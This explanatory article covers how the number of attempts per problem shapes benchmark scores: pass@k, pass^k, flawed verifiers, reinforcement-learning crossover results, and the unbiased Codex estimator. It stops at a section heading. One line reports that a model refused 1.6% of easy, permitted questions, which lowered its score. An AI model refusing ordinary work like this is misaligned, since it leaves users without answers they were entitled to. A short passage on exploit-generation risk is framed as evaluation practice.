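# How the number of attempts per problem changes benchmark scores and how well they can be predicted

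## What it means to give a model several attempts

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare AI models and track their progress. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice, while generative benchmarks require the model to produce the answer itself, such as a working function, a solution to a maths problem, or a patch for a bug in real software. Language models often answer the same question differently each time, so an evaluator has to decide how many attempts the model gets. An attempt, or sample, is one complete answer to one problem, and k is the number of attempts the score allows per problem. The usual multi-attempt score, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds.

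The number of attempts, k, can change a score substantially. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), Wang, Cassano and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. The model solved 41.3% with one attempt and 60.6% with 200.

### Why attempts differ

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then continues from that token, so an early difference affects everything after it. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At higher temperatures the software draws unlikely tokens more often, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token.

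Attempts can differ even at temperature 0, which in theory should make them identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". They differed because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the sum. On a shared server, that order depends on how many other requests are running at that moment. Once the company's engineers removed this dependence, all 1,000 answers were the same.

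The differences matter more for agents, meaning models that run commands and read the results over many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the spread. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the agent had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then the agent planned to search for the class in one and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and fixed the issue.

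Success on a given problem is therefore partly luck. The success probability p is the chance that a single attempt by a given model at a given problem passes the check. It depends on the settings as well as the model. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the coding model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with the same surrounding software.

### What counts as a success

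A verifier is a procedure that sorts attempts into correct and incorrect. For a maths problem, it can compare the final answer with a known one. For code, it is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. There is no partial credit, so a program that fails one test out of eight counts as incorrect.

Unit tests sometimes accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) found that a benchmark's tests had accepted a faulty ChatGPT program. The program was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order, but its last step converted the sorted list into a set, which does not preserve order. When the team enlarged the test suite 80-fold, pass@k fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on k.

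Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently over 64 runs. Engineers found material flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In one case the tests imported a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix would fail unless it happened to use that name.

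So p measures how often the verifier accepts an answer, which can differ from how often the answer is correct, and the gap can grow with k. If a model cannot solve a problem but 1% of its wrong answers pass weak tests, one attempt has a 1% chance of being accepted. With 100 attempts, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An over-strict test has the opposite effect. If it rejects every valid answer the model can produce, p is zero and extra attempts gain nothing.

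### Pass@k and its origin

The formula follows from p in two steps. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its problems. For N problems with success probabilities p₁, …, p_N,

pass@k = (1/N) · Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

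At k = 1, pass@k is the average of the success probabilities. Some authors call pass@k coverage, since it is also the expected share of the benchmark's problems solved with k attempts at each. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed, again averaged over the problems, and it measures reliability. The two can differ greatly. In another of the configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues ran, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

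Independence here means that each attempt starts afresh, without using the earlier failures, but the attempts may still be similar. Wang and colleagues observed that repeated sampling often yields small variations on the same program, which leave a mistaken idea in place. In the formula, a problem where this mistake persists has a p close to zero, so more attempts help slowly or not at all.

Scoring by "any of several tries" predates the name. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that turned line-by-line pseudocode into C++ programs. It ranked candidate translations for each line and tried combinations of them, compiling and testing one per trial, until a program passed the public test cases or the budget ran out. The program was then also checked on hidden test cases. The paper measured "success rate at B", the fraction of programs that the system got right within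 B trials, and a budget of 100 trials raised it from 25.6% to 44.7%. The basic search started with the most probable combination, worked down, and never repeated one, so its trials were not independent draws and the formula above does not describe them.

The version now in use comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), whose paper *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* introduced OpenAI's Codex, a language model further trained on public code. They credited the metric to Kulal and colleagues, applied it to independent samples from the model, and released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and, according to the abstract, 70.2% with 100. The results table gives 46.8% for ten samples and 72.3% for 100. By 2026 frontier models scored 95% or more on HumanEval,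 according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), so extra attempts can add little to their scores.

A user of Codex would have got the pass@100 score of 70.2% only with a way to pick a correct answer out of the 100 samples. Chen and colleagues measured how much the selection method matters on Codex-S, a version with further training on standalone functions. With 100 samples per problem, Codex-S solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used the unit tests to choose a sample, and 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token.

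### Three problems worked through

Chen and colleagues print three HumanEval problems with Codex's success probability on each. The easy one asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list (p = 0.9). The middle one asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list (p = 0.17). The hard one asks for a function that undoes a given text-scrambling routine (p = 0.005). If these three were the whole benchmark, the formula would give:

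| Problem | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each element (p = 0.9) | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of odd numbers (p = 0.17) | 17% | 84% | 100% |
| Undo the scrambling (p = 0.005) | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| **pass@k (average)** | **36%** | **63%** | **80%** |

Almost all of the gain between one attempt and ten comes from the middle problem. By k = 10 the easy problem is almost certain to have been solved, and the chance of solving the hard one has barely risen. Between 10 and 100 attempts, most of the gain comes from the hard problem, which would need 139 attempts to reach a 50% chance of being solved at least once.

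Suppose someone knows only the average success probability, 0.358, and uses it in the formula for ten attempts. They would get 1 − (1 − 0.358)^10, or about 99%, but the true value is 63%. The calculation treats the benchmark as three copies of one moderately hard problem. A model would nearly always solve such a problem within ten attempts, but it would rarely solve one with p = 0.005.

For any k above 1, this shortcut overestimates the score unless every problem has the same p, in which case it is exact. An increase in p raises pass@k by less when p is already high, so the average of the per-problem scores is lower than the score of a problem with the average p. (Formally, this is Jensen's inequality, which applies because 1 − (1 − p)^k is a concave function of p.) There is no standard correction, because benchmarks with the same mean p can have quite different pass@k scores. For example,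 three problems with success probabilities of 1, 0.075 and 0 also have a mean of 0.358, but their pass@10 is 51% and their pass@100 is 67%. The score stays at 67% with more attempts because the third problem is never solved.

What fixes pass@k is the difficulty distribution, meaning how one model's success probabilities are spread over the problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) has the general form, with P(p) as the density of problems at each success probability:

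pass@k = 1 − ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k P(p) dp

Real models show the effect too. In the LiveCodeBench tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 41.3% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 41.4% with one attempt. With 200 attempts, GPT-4o reached 60.6% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 reached 53.2%. Nobody could have predicted that gap from the pass@1 scores, and in other cases the ranking of two models reverses as k grows.

### Scaling laws

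Evaluators also want to predict how a model will score before it is trained. They use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate performance to a resource, such as training computation or the number of attempts. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as a power law in model size, data and training computation. Some of these trends held over ranges spanning a factor of more than ten million.

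The usual form, with C for the resource, is

error = E + A / C^α

The exponent α determines how fast the error falls. With α = 0.3, ten times the compute roughly halves the second term; with α = 0.15, halving it takes about a hundred times the compute. The prefactor A sets the overall size of that term. E is the irreducible error, which remains no matter how much of the resource is added. If E is zero, the formula is a pure power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If E is positive, the curve flattens towards E.

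For generative benchmarks, the "error" is usually the negative log pass rate, −log(pass@k). It is zero when the model solves every problem and grows without limit as pass@k approaches zero. In the three-problem example, it is 1.03 at one attempt, 0.46 at ten and 0.23 at a hundred (using natural logarithms). *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) fits this quantity against training compute and lets E, A and α vary with k, so the choice of k for the score also determines the curve used for the forecast.

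An evaluator must first decide which k suits the question, and then how many samples, n, to draw for each problem. Some number c of those samples will be correct. Chen and colleagues drew 200 per problem for scores up to k = 100, and used an unbiased estimator, one whose average over repeated experiments equals the true value. Even 200 samples is not many for a problem with p = 0.005, because they yield one success on average and none about 37% of the time, which makes the problem look impossible. Finally, the evaluator must decide how far to trust a prediction beyond the data, whether to more attempts than anyone sampled or to a larger model than anyone has trained.

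## Choosing the number of attempts for the question being asked

The right number of attempts depends on how the answers will be used. Someone who asks a chatbot a question and acts on the reply uses one attempt, so pass@1 describes their chances. A programmer with a good set of tests can have the model try twenty times and keep a version that passes, so pass@20 applies. A company that lets an agent handle refunds unattended needs it to succeed on every run, so the relevant measure is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

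These measures diverge quickly as k grows. For a problem with a success probability of 0.9, the chance of at least one success in ten runs (pass@10) is 1 − 0.1^10, or nearly 100%, while the chance that all ten runs succeed (pass^10) is 0.9^10, or about 35%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) recommends reporting the average pass rate, pass@k and pass^k together, because none of them can replace the others.

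In tests for dangerous capabilities, one success can be all that matters. Suppose a model writes a working exploit for some software flaw in 1% of its attempts. A pass@1 of 1% understates the risk, because an attacker who can test each attempt on a copy of the software has an 87% chance of getting a working exploit within 200 attempts. The k for such a test should be the number of attempts an attacker could generate and check. Checking often limits that number more than generating does. Running a program takes seconds, but testing a laboratory protocol can take weeks, so a k in the hundreds is realistic for exploits and much less so for protocols.

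### Selecting the right answer

Pass@k assumes that someone or something can recognise a correct answer. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that knows the unit tests. With one sample per problem, Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when the answer was selected using the unit tests, and 44.5% when it was selected by highest average log-probability, a measure of the model's own confidence. Selecting by confidence therefore achieved about 7 of the 40 percentage points gained by selecting with the unit tests. Ranking the samples by total log-probability could do slightly worse than picking one at random.

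Chen and colleagues were considering an autocomplete tool that shows the user a single suggestion and has no tests to run. The relevant score for that tool is 44.5%.

Where answers are short, as in maths, a common substitute for an oracle is a vote among the attempts. A vote returns the correct answer only if it is the most frequent one. If a model gives the right answer in 20% of its attempts and one wrong answer in 40%, its pass@100 is almost 100%, but a vote over 100 attempts will nearly always return the wrong answer. Anyone who quotes pass@k for a product should know what selects among the attempts in that product. If nothing does, they should report the score for the answers users will actually receive.

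### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools and talk with users. To estimate it from n samples of which c are correct, one takes every possible set of k samples and computes the share of sets with no failure in them:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With k = 4, six samples can form 15 sets. If five of the six samples are correct, 5 of the 15 sets contain no failure, so the estimated chance that all four attempts succeed is 33%. The pass@4 estimate from the same samples is 100%, since any four of them include a success.

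Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used exactly this design, with six samples and k = 4, on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same task. The strictest score, family pass^4, requires the model to answer all four versions correctly four times each, which makes 16 correct answers out of 16. Six of the 18 models scored as follows:

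| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try (pass@1) but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Modest gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points at pass@1 and by 29.4 points on family pass^4.

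Raising pass@1 to the sixteenth power does not predict these scores. For GPT-6.2 Astra it gives 0.978^16, or 70%, far below the 92.4% the model achieved. The model's failures are concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong, and it is almost perfect on the rest. Applying the average success probability to every problem overestimates pass@k, and it underestimates pass^k, because p^k is a convex function of p. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model got wrong in all six samples. The other half came from questions that it got right some of the time, which are the only ones where a retry could help.

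A whole family counts as failed if any one of its 16 attempts fails, so even rare failures can lower the score a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its attempts, and this alone lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%. Grader mistakes also lower the score. When Kelly and colleagues had another model audit the failures, it flagged about 0.3% of all attempts as wrongly failed or at least defensible. If such mistakes were equally likely on every attempt, a perfect model would score 0.997^16, or about 95%. They probably cluster on a few ambiguous questions, which would make the loss smaller.

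### Rankings that reverse

Suppose model A always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the rest, while model B has a 30% chance of solving each problem on each attempt.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, pass@k | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B, pass@k | 30% | 51% | 97% |
| Model A, pass^k | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B, pass^k | 30% | 9% | below 0.001% |

Model A is better for a user who takes the first answer. Model B is far better with a verifier and ten attempts, but it is useless for a job that must work every time. At k = 1, pass@k is the average success probability, and as k grows it approaches the share of problems whose success probability is above zero. If one model has the higher average and the other can solve more problems at least occasionally, their ranking must flip at some k.

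GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol show this pattern faintly in Kelly and colleagues' table. Astra leads at pass@1 and pass^4, and Sol leads at pass@4. The differences at pass@1 and pass@4 are within the margins of error of 1.2 to 1.5 points, so they don't show which model is better on either measure. But Astra's three scores are within 0.4 points of one another, as they would be for a model that gets nearly every question either always right or always wrong, while Sol's span 2.6 points.

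### The dispute over reinforcement learning

The best-known reversals concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models trained this way with their base models, the same models before this training. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) reports that the trained model was ahead at k = 1, but the base model had overtaken it by k = 256. Many researchers took this as evidence that reinforcement learning only concentrates a model on solutions it could already produce.

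Later experiments have reproduced the reversal, but at very different values of k. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems. One of their methods was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which draws several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They then drew 256 samples per test problem:

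| Benchmark | Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Base | 63.1% | 88.1% | 93.6% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| | GRPO | 76.2% | 88.0% | 91.7% | 93.0% | 94.7% |
| Olympiad | Base | 25.0% | 52.0% | 63.4% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| | GRPO | 37.5% | 55.7% | 63.8% | 66.9% | 72.0% |
| AIME 2024 | Base | 13.9% | 36.1% | 47.4% | 54.2% | 70.0% |
| | GRPO | 28.4% | 47.5% | 57.4% | 61.7% | 73.3% |

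The base model matches the other model at k = 8 on MATH and passes it between k = 32 and k = 64 on the Olympiad problems. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, it is still behind at k = 256, but the gap has narrowed to one problem.

Retraining the same model with a different random seed can change its score by about as much as the reversal. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, repeated GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B with three random seeds. On the test set of Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, the base model rose from 10.2% at k = 1 to 69.1% at k = 256, while the average for the trained versions rose from 25.1% to 68.3%. The 0.8-point gap at k = 256 is about the same size as the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.7 points. There was no reversal on the easier MATH500, where the base model scored 96.2%, compared with 97.2% after training.

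Zhou attributes the loss to GRPO rarely having a correct answer to reinforce on hard problems. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92% of the time. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model's answers less varied, and the rare solution can disappear. As a remedy, Zhou kept the model close to its base version on problems where eight base attempts had produced no success. The model then reached 29.0% at k = 1 and 73.0% at k = 256, beating the base model at both values. This suggests that the reversal is avoidable, though the evidence on which problems are lost is weaker. Zhou's tables list 654 lost problems among those that the base model rarely solves but only 201 lost problems in total, which cannot both be right for the same set.

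The most careful test so far is Yang's. Two curves can appear to cross because of chance in sampling, and separate error bars at each k cannot rule this out, because the estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples. Yang therefore required evidence, for the curve as a whole, that the trained model was ahead at some smaller k and behind at some larger one. Of nine publicly released models, tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after a correction for testing nine models.

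The token limit mattered as much as k. An answer that hits the limit before reaching a conclusion counts as wrong, and base models often ramble. At 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's answers and 12.2% of those from its trained version, DeepScaleR-1.5B. On the same 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR never fell behind the base model at that limit. At 16,000 tokens the two models' curves visibly crossed, but the statistics did not support the crossing. The curves also crossed at 32,000 tokens, this time with statistical support.

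Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data and allowed 32,000 tokens. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at a k between 11 and 63. For two models with 7 billion parameters, the data did not support a loss at any k up to 128. Yang also trained one small base model in several ways and tested the resulting models up to k = 4,096 on 3,000 new problems. All four versions trained with GRPO dropped below the base model near k = 200 and stayed below it. A version trained on example solutions (supervised fine-tuning) stayed ahead of the base model at every k.

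The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the trained model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. On average the training helped with hard problems, but on 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer. Such a loss barely changes pass@1. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, pass@1 on that problem drops by about one percentage point, while pass@256 drops from 92% to 2.5%.

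The same result appears in a milder form with agents. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of about 500 tasks from five business settings, such as booking and banking support. The training raised the average pass rate by 3.9 to 14.5 points, depending on the setting. At k = 5 the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at k = 20 it had almost disappeared, but the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 were higher after training.

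In all of these experiments, reinforcement learning improved results for anyone who takes the model's first answer. The claim that it reduces the number of problems a model can solve holds only for some models, at values of k from about ten to several hundred, and the loss involves a small share of the problems.

### Lucky guesses and false acceptances

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, argue that setting k too high gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by chance and makes models harder to tell apart. They recommend values between 2 and 32 and stop at 32 themselves, but they don't test this argument experimentally. A cap at 32 can also hide a change in which method scores higher. In the Olympiad results from Xu and colleagues, GRPO is ahead at k = 32 but behind at k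 = 64.

How much luck can contribute depends on the number of possible answers. If a model guesses blindly among M equally likely answers, its chance of at least one hit in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 1/M)^k

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so M is 1,000. Blind guessing gives 0.1% at k = 1, 23% at k = 256, 63% at k = 1,000 and 98% at k = 4,096. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25% at k = 1 and 94% at k = 10, so a large-k score is weak evidence of knowledge.

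Real models guess some answers more often than others. A model that narrows the options to 50 plausible numbers, including the correct one, and picks among them at random has a 64% chance of a hit within 50 attempts, while a model that always returns the same wrong number never scores. Models with varied answers are therefore more likely to be right by luck. Reinforcement learning tends to make answers less varied, so some of the base models' advantage at large k could be luck.

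Checking the reasoning as well as the answer is the direct way to tell whether a model guessed, but the number of successes is also some evidence. The base model succeeded in 14 of 128 attempts at the AIME problem that Yang's trained model never solved. Random guessing among 1,000 answers would produce at least one correct answer in 128 attempts only about 12% of the time.

A faulty verifier has the same effect as lucky guessing. If it accepts a fraction f of wrong attempts, the success probability it reports is

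p + (1 − p) · f

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.1 on each attempt and the checker accepts wrong answers with probability f = 0.01, the apparent success rate per attempt is 0.109. This raises the score at ten attempts from 65% to 68%, an error many evaluators could accept. The error is far larger on problems the model cannot solve, where, as in the earlier example of weak tests, the apparent score rises from 1% at one attempt to 63% at a hundred. If such problems make up a fifth of a benchmark, false acceptances on them add 0.2 percentage points to pass@1 and nearly 13 to pass@100. Before trusting a score at large k, an evaluator should read the accepted answers on problems where only one or two samples passed, since lucky guesses and false acceptances will be most common there.

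### Settings to fix together with k

A pass@k score is hard to interpret without the sampling temperature, because the best temperature depends on k. Chen and colleagues found that for a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A single attempt does best when it stays close to the model's most likely answer. With 100 attempts, more variety helps even if each attempt is a little worse, because only one has to be right. An evaluator can use one temperature for the whole curve or pick the best one for each k. If they pick the best for each k, the pass@1 and pass@100 scores come from different temperatures, and a user who fixes one temperature will not get both.

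The reinforcement-learning results may also depend on temperature. Zhou, Yang, and Le and colleagues all sampled at 0.6, and a trained model with less varied answers might do better at large k with a higher temperature. Zhou expects that no temperature would bring back a solution whose probability training has driven close to zero, but lists this as an untested prediction. All three also set top-p to 0.95, which restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. A solution that depends on a token outside that set can never be sampled, however many attempts the evaluator allows.

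Even the wording around the problem can change the score. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with two system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the task) that differed only in the name they gave the agent. Over ten coding tasks with eight attempts each, pass@5 was 98.8% under one name and 79.3% under the other. On ten tasks, that gap amounts to only about two problems, but it is large enough to decide a ranking.

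The attempts must also be independent. This is easy to arrange for a single question, as long as no cache returns a stored answer to a repeated prompt. Agents need more care because they edit files, install software and change their environment in other ways. If the evaluator does not restore the original environment between runs, the second attempt starts with the changes left by the first, and the formula for pass@k no longer applies.

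Two models compared at the same k can also use very different amounts of computation. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) found that 40 steps of reinforcement learning lengthened the answers of the small model Qwen3-0.6B from about 585 tokens to more than 2,000. Because the trained model uses over three times as many tokens per attempt, a comparison at equal token use would match its pass@64 with the untrained model's score at k = 200 or more. The base model can also be the one that uses more tokens, as with the rambling base model in Yang's experiments, so an evaluator has to measure token use each time.

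Users of current models have a similar choice between one long attempt and several short ones. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon used an average of 6,616 tokens of reasoning per question and scored 95.6% with one attempt. Gemini 4 Argon used an average of 1,838, so four attempts used about 7,400 tokens, and its pass@4 was 96.4%. The difference is within the margin of error, so the two options are about equally good at roughly equal token counts, as long as something can pick out Argon's correct answer. Otherwise, Argon's relevant score is its pass@1 of 94.1%.

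### Test cases are not attempts

For each problem, the unbiased estimator of pass@k uses the number of samples, n, and the number of correct samples, c. Jiang and colleagues describe a mistake in which the evaluator enters the number of unit tests as n and the number of tests passed as c. The tests all run on one program, so they are parts of a single attempt.

They illustrate the mistake with two agents that each submit one program. One program passes 4 of its 10 tests and the other passes 2 of its 5. With the tests entered as attempts, the estimates of pass@5 are

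1 − C(6, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 6/252 = 97.6%

for the program with ten tests, and 100% for the program with five, because it failed only three tests and no set of five can consist of failures alone. Both programs are in fact wrong. The correct entries are n = 1 and c = 0 in both cases, which gives a pass@1 of zero and no estimate of pass@5 at all.

In a simulation with three artificial agents, ten tasks and eight attempts per task, the mistaken method gave scores of 96% to 98%, while the correct one gave 0% to 12.5%. Jiang and colleagues call the mistake current practice, but the faulty code they tested was in their own evaluation framework, so their results do not show how common it is elsewhere. They also ran the coding agent Claude Code once on each of five real problems from SWE-bench Verified. Its patches passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but it solved one of the five problems.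 A reader can often spot the error from the set-up alone, because one run per task is not enough to estimate pass@5.

The corrected score, called "reliability@k", is ordinary pass@k, which rises with k. The name could also lead readers to confuse it with pass^k, which falls as k increases.

### Values of k in use

No single k is standard, and the choice follows the cost of an attempt and the purpose of the test.

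| Evaluation | Subject | Samples per problem | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | Consistency on easy questions | 6 | 1 and 4 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Coding agents | 8 | 5 |
| Milletarì and Kundu | Agents in business tasks | at least 20 | 1, 5 and 20 |
| Le and colleagues | Training methods for reasoning | at least 32 | up to 32 |
| Chen and colleagues | Short Python functions | 200 | 1, 10 and 100 |
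| Xu and colleagues | Training methods for maths | 256 | 1 to 256 |
| Zhou | Effects of reinforcement learning | 256 | 1 to 256 |
| Yang | Effects of reinforcement learning | 64 to 4,096 | 1 to 4,096 |

The agent evaluations use 20 attempts or fewer. A single run can involve dozens of commands, and Jiang and colleagues point out that an engineer does not run a coding agent fifty times on one task and keep the best result. Repeated runs still help measure pass@1 and pass^k more precisely. Research on what training does to a model's rarest solutions uses values in the hundreds, because each sample takes little compute and nobody intends to deploy the model with that many attempts. Zhou recommends publishing the whole curve from k = 1 upwards, since scores at low and high k can move in opposite directions. Readers can then look up the k that fits their own use.

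## Estimating the score from a limited number of samples

The formula for pass@k needs each problem's success probability p, which nobody knows. An evaluator can only draw samples, count the correct ones and estimate the score from the counts. There are three common ways to do this:

- In the k-sample method, the evaluator draws exactly k samples per problem and marks the problem as solved if any of them is correct.
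- For the plug-in estimate, the evaluator draws n samples, finds that c are correct, and puts the observed success rate into the formula, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k.
- For the Codex estimator, which Chen and colleagues introduced, the evaluator draws n samples, with n at least k, and computes 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose 2 of 20 samples are correct and the evaluator wants pass@10. The Codex estimator gives 1 − 43,758/184,756, or 76.3%. The plug-in estimate from the same samples gives 1 − 0.9^10, or 65.1%, which is 11 points lower.

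### Bias and noise

A biased estimate is wrong on average, while a noisy one scatters widely from one repetition of the experiment to the next.

The k-sample method is noisy but unbiased. Its result for one problem is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k and 0 otherwise, so its average is exactly pass@k. Chen and colleagues (2021) also called the method unbiased but objected to its high variance. Extra samples reduce this variance, not bias, although the documentation of DeepEval, a tool for testing language models, recommends them as a way to reduce the risk of bias from a small set. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives high variance as the reason for drawing 20 samples per problem during training and 128 in its more thorough evaluations.

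The plug-in estimate is the biased one. *QuestA* (2025) rejects it for "excessive variance", which is the wrong complaint, as a worked case shows. Suppose the true p is 0.1, so that the true pass@10 is 65.1%, and the evaluator draws 20 samples. The number of correct ones varies from run to run:

| Correct samples (c) | Chance of this c | Codex estimator | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% | 0% | 0% |
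| 1 | 27.0% | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 28.5% | 76.3% | 65.1% |
| 3 | 19.0% | 89.5% | 80.3% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| 5 or more | 4.3% | 98.4% or more | 94.4% or more |
| **Average over all runs** | | **65.1%** | **56.8%** |

The plug-in estimate is 8 points too low on average over all runs. When c is 2, it is exactly right and the Codex estimator is 11 points too high, but this happens in fewer than a third of runs.

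For a single problem, the plug-in estimate's bias hardly matters. Its standard deviation here is 27.4 points, compared with 29.3 for the Codex estimator. Its root-mean-square error, which includes the bias, is 28.6 points, still slightly smaller than the Codex estimator's. But a benchmark averages over many problems, which reduces noise but not bias. With 164 problems like this one, the noise falls to about 2 points under either method, and the plug-in estimate is still 8 points too low.

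The k-sample method has a standard deviation of 47.7 points on this problem, but it uses only ten samples. A fairer comparison is to split the 20 samples into two batches of ten and average the results, which lowers the standard deviation to 33.7 points. The Codex estimator lowers it to 29.3 points with the same 20 samples because it averages over every possible batch of ten.

### Why the Codex estimator is unbiased

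The proof takes four steps:

1. Pick any k of the n samples. They are independent, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k.
2. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k samples. Since n − c samples failed, C(n − c, k) of these subsets contain nothing but failures. The ratio C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is therefore the share of subsets that fail entirely.
3. The expected value of this share is the average, over all subsets, of the probability that a subset fails entirely. That probability is (1 − p)^k for every subset. The subsets overlap, so their outcomes are not independent, but the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values with or without independence.
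4. One minus the share therefore has the expected value 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is pass@k for that problem. Averaging over problems preserves this.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves the result in this way. Chen and colleagues derived it algebraically from the binomial distribution of c. The Lehmann–Scheffé theorem implies that no other unbiased estimate from the same n samples has a lower variance.

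One easily violated condition of the proof is that n must be at least k. When k is larger than n, there is generally no unbiased estimate, and *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that testing more problems does not remove this limit.

The other condition is that n must not depend on the results. To save money, an evaluator might stop sampling a problem after its first success. This is harmless if the evaluator only needs to know whether the model succeeded within k attempts, but it biases the Codex estimator because c no longer follows a binomial distribution. With p = 0.1, stopping at the first success and then computing c/n gives an average pass@1 of 25.6%, more than twice the true value of 10%.

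### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

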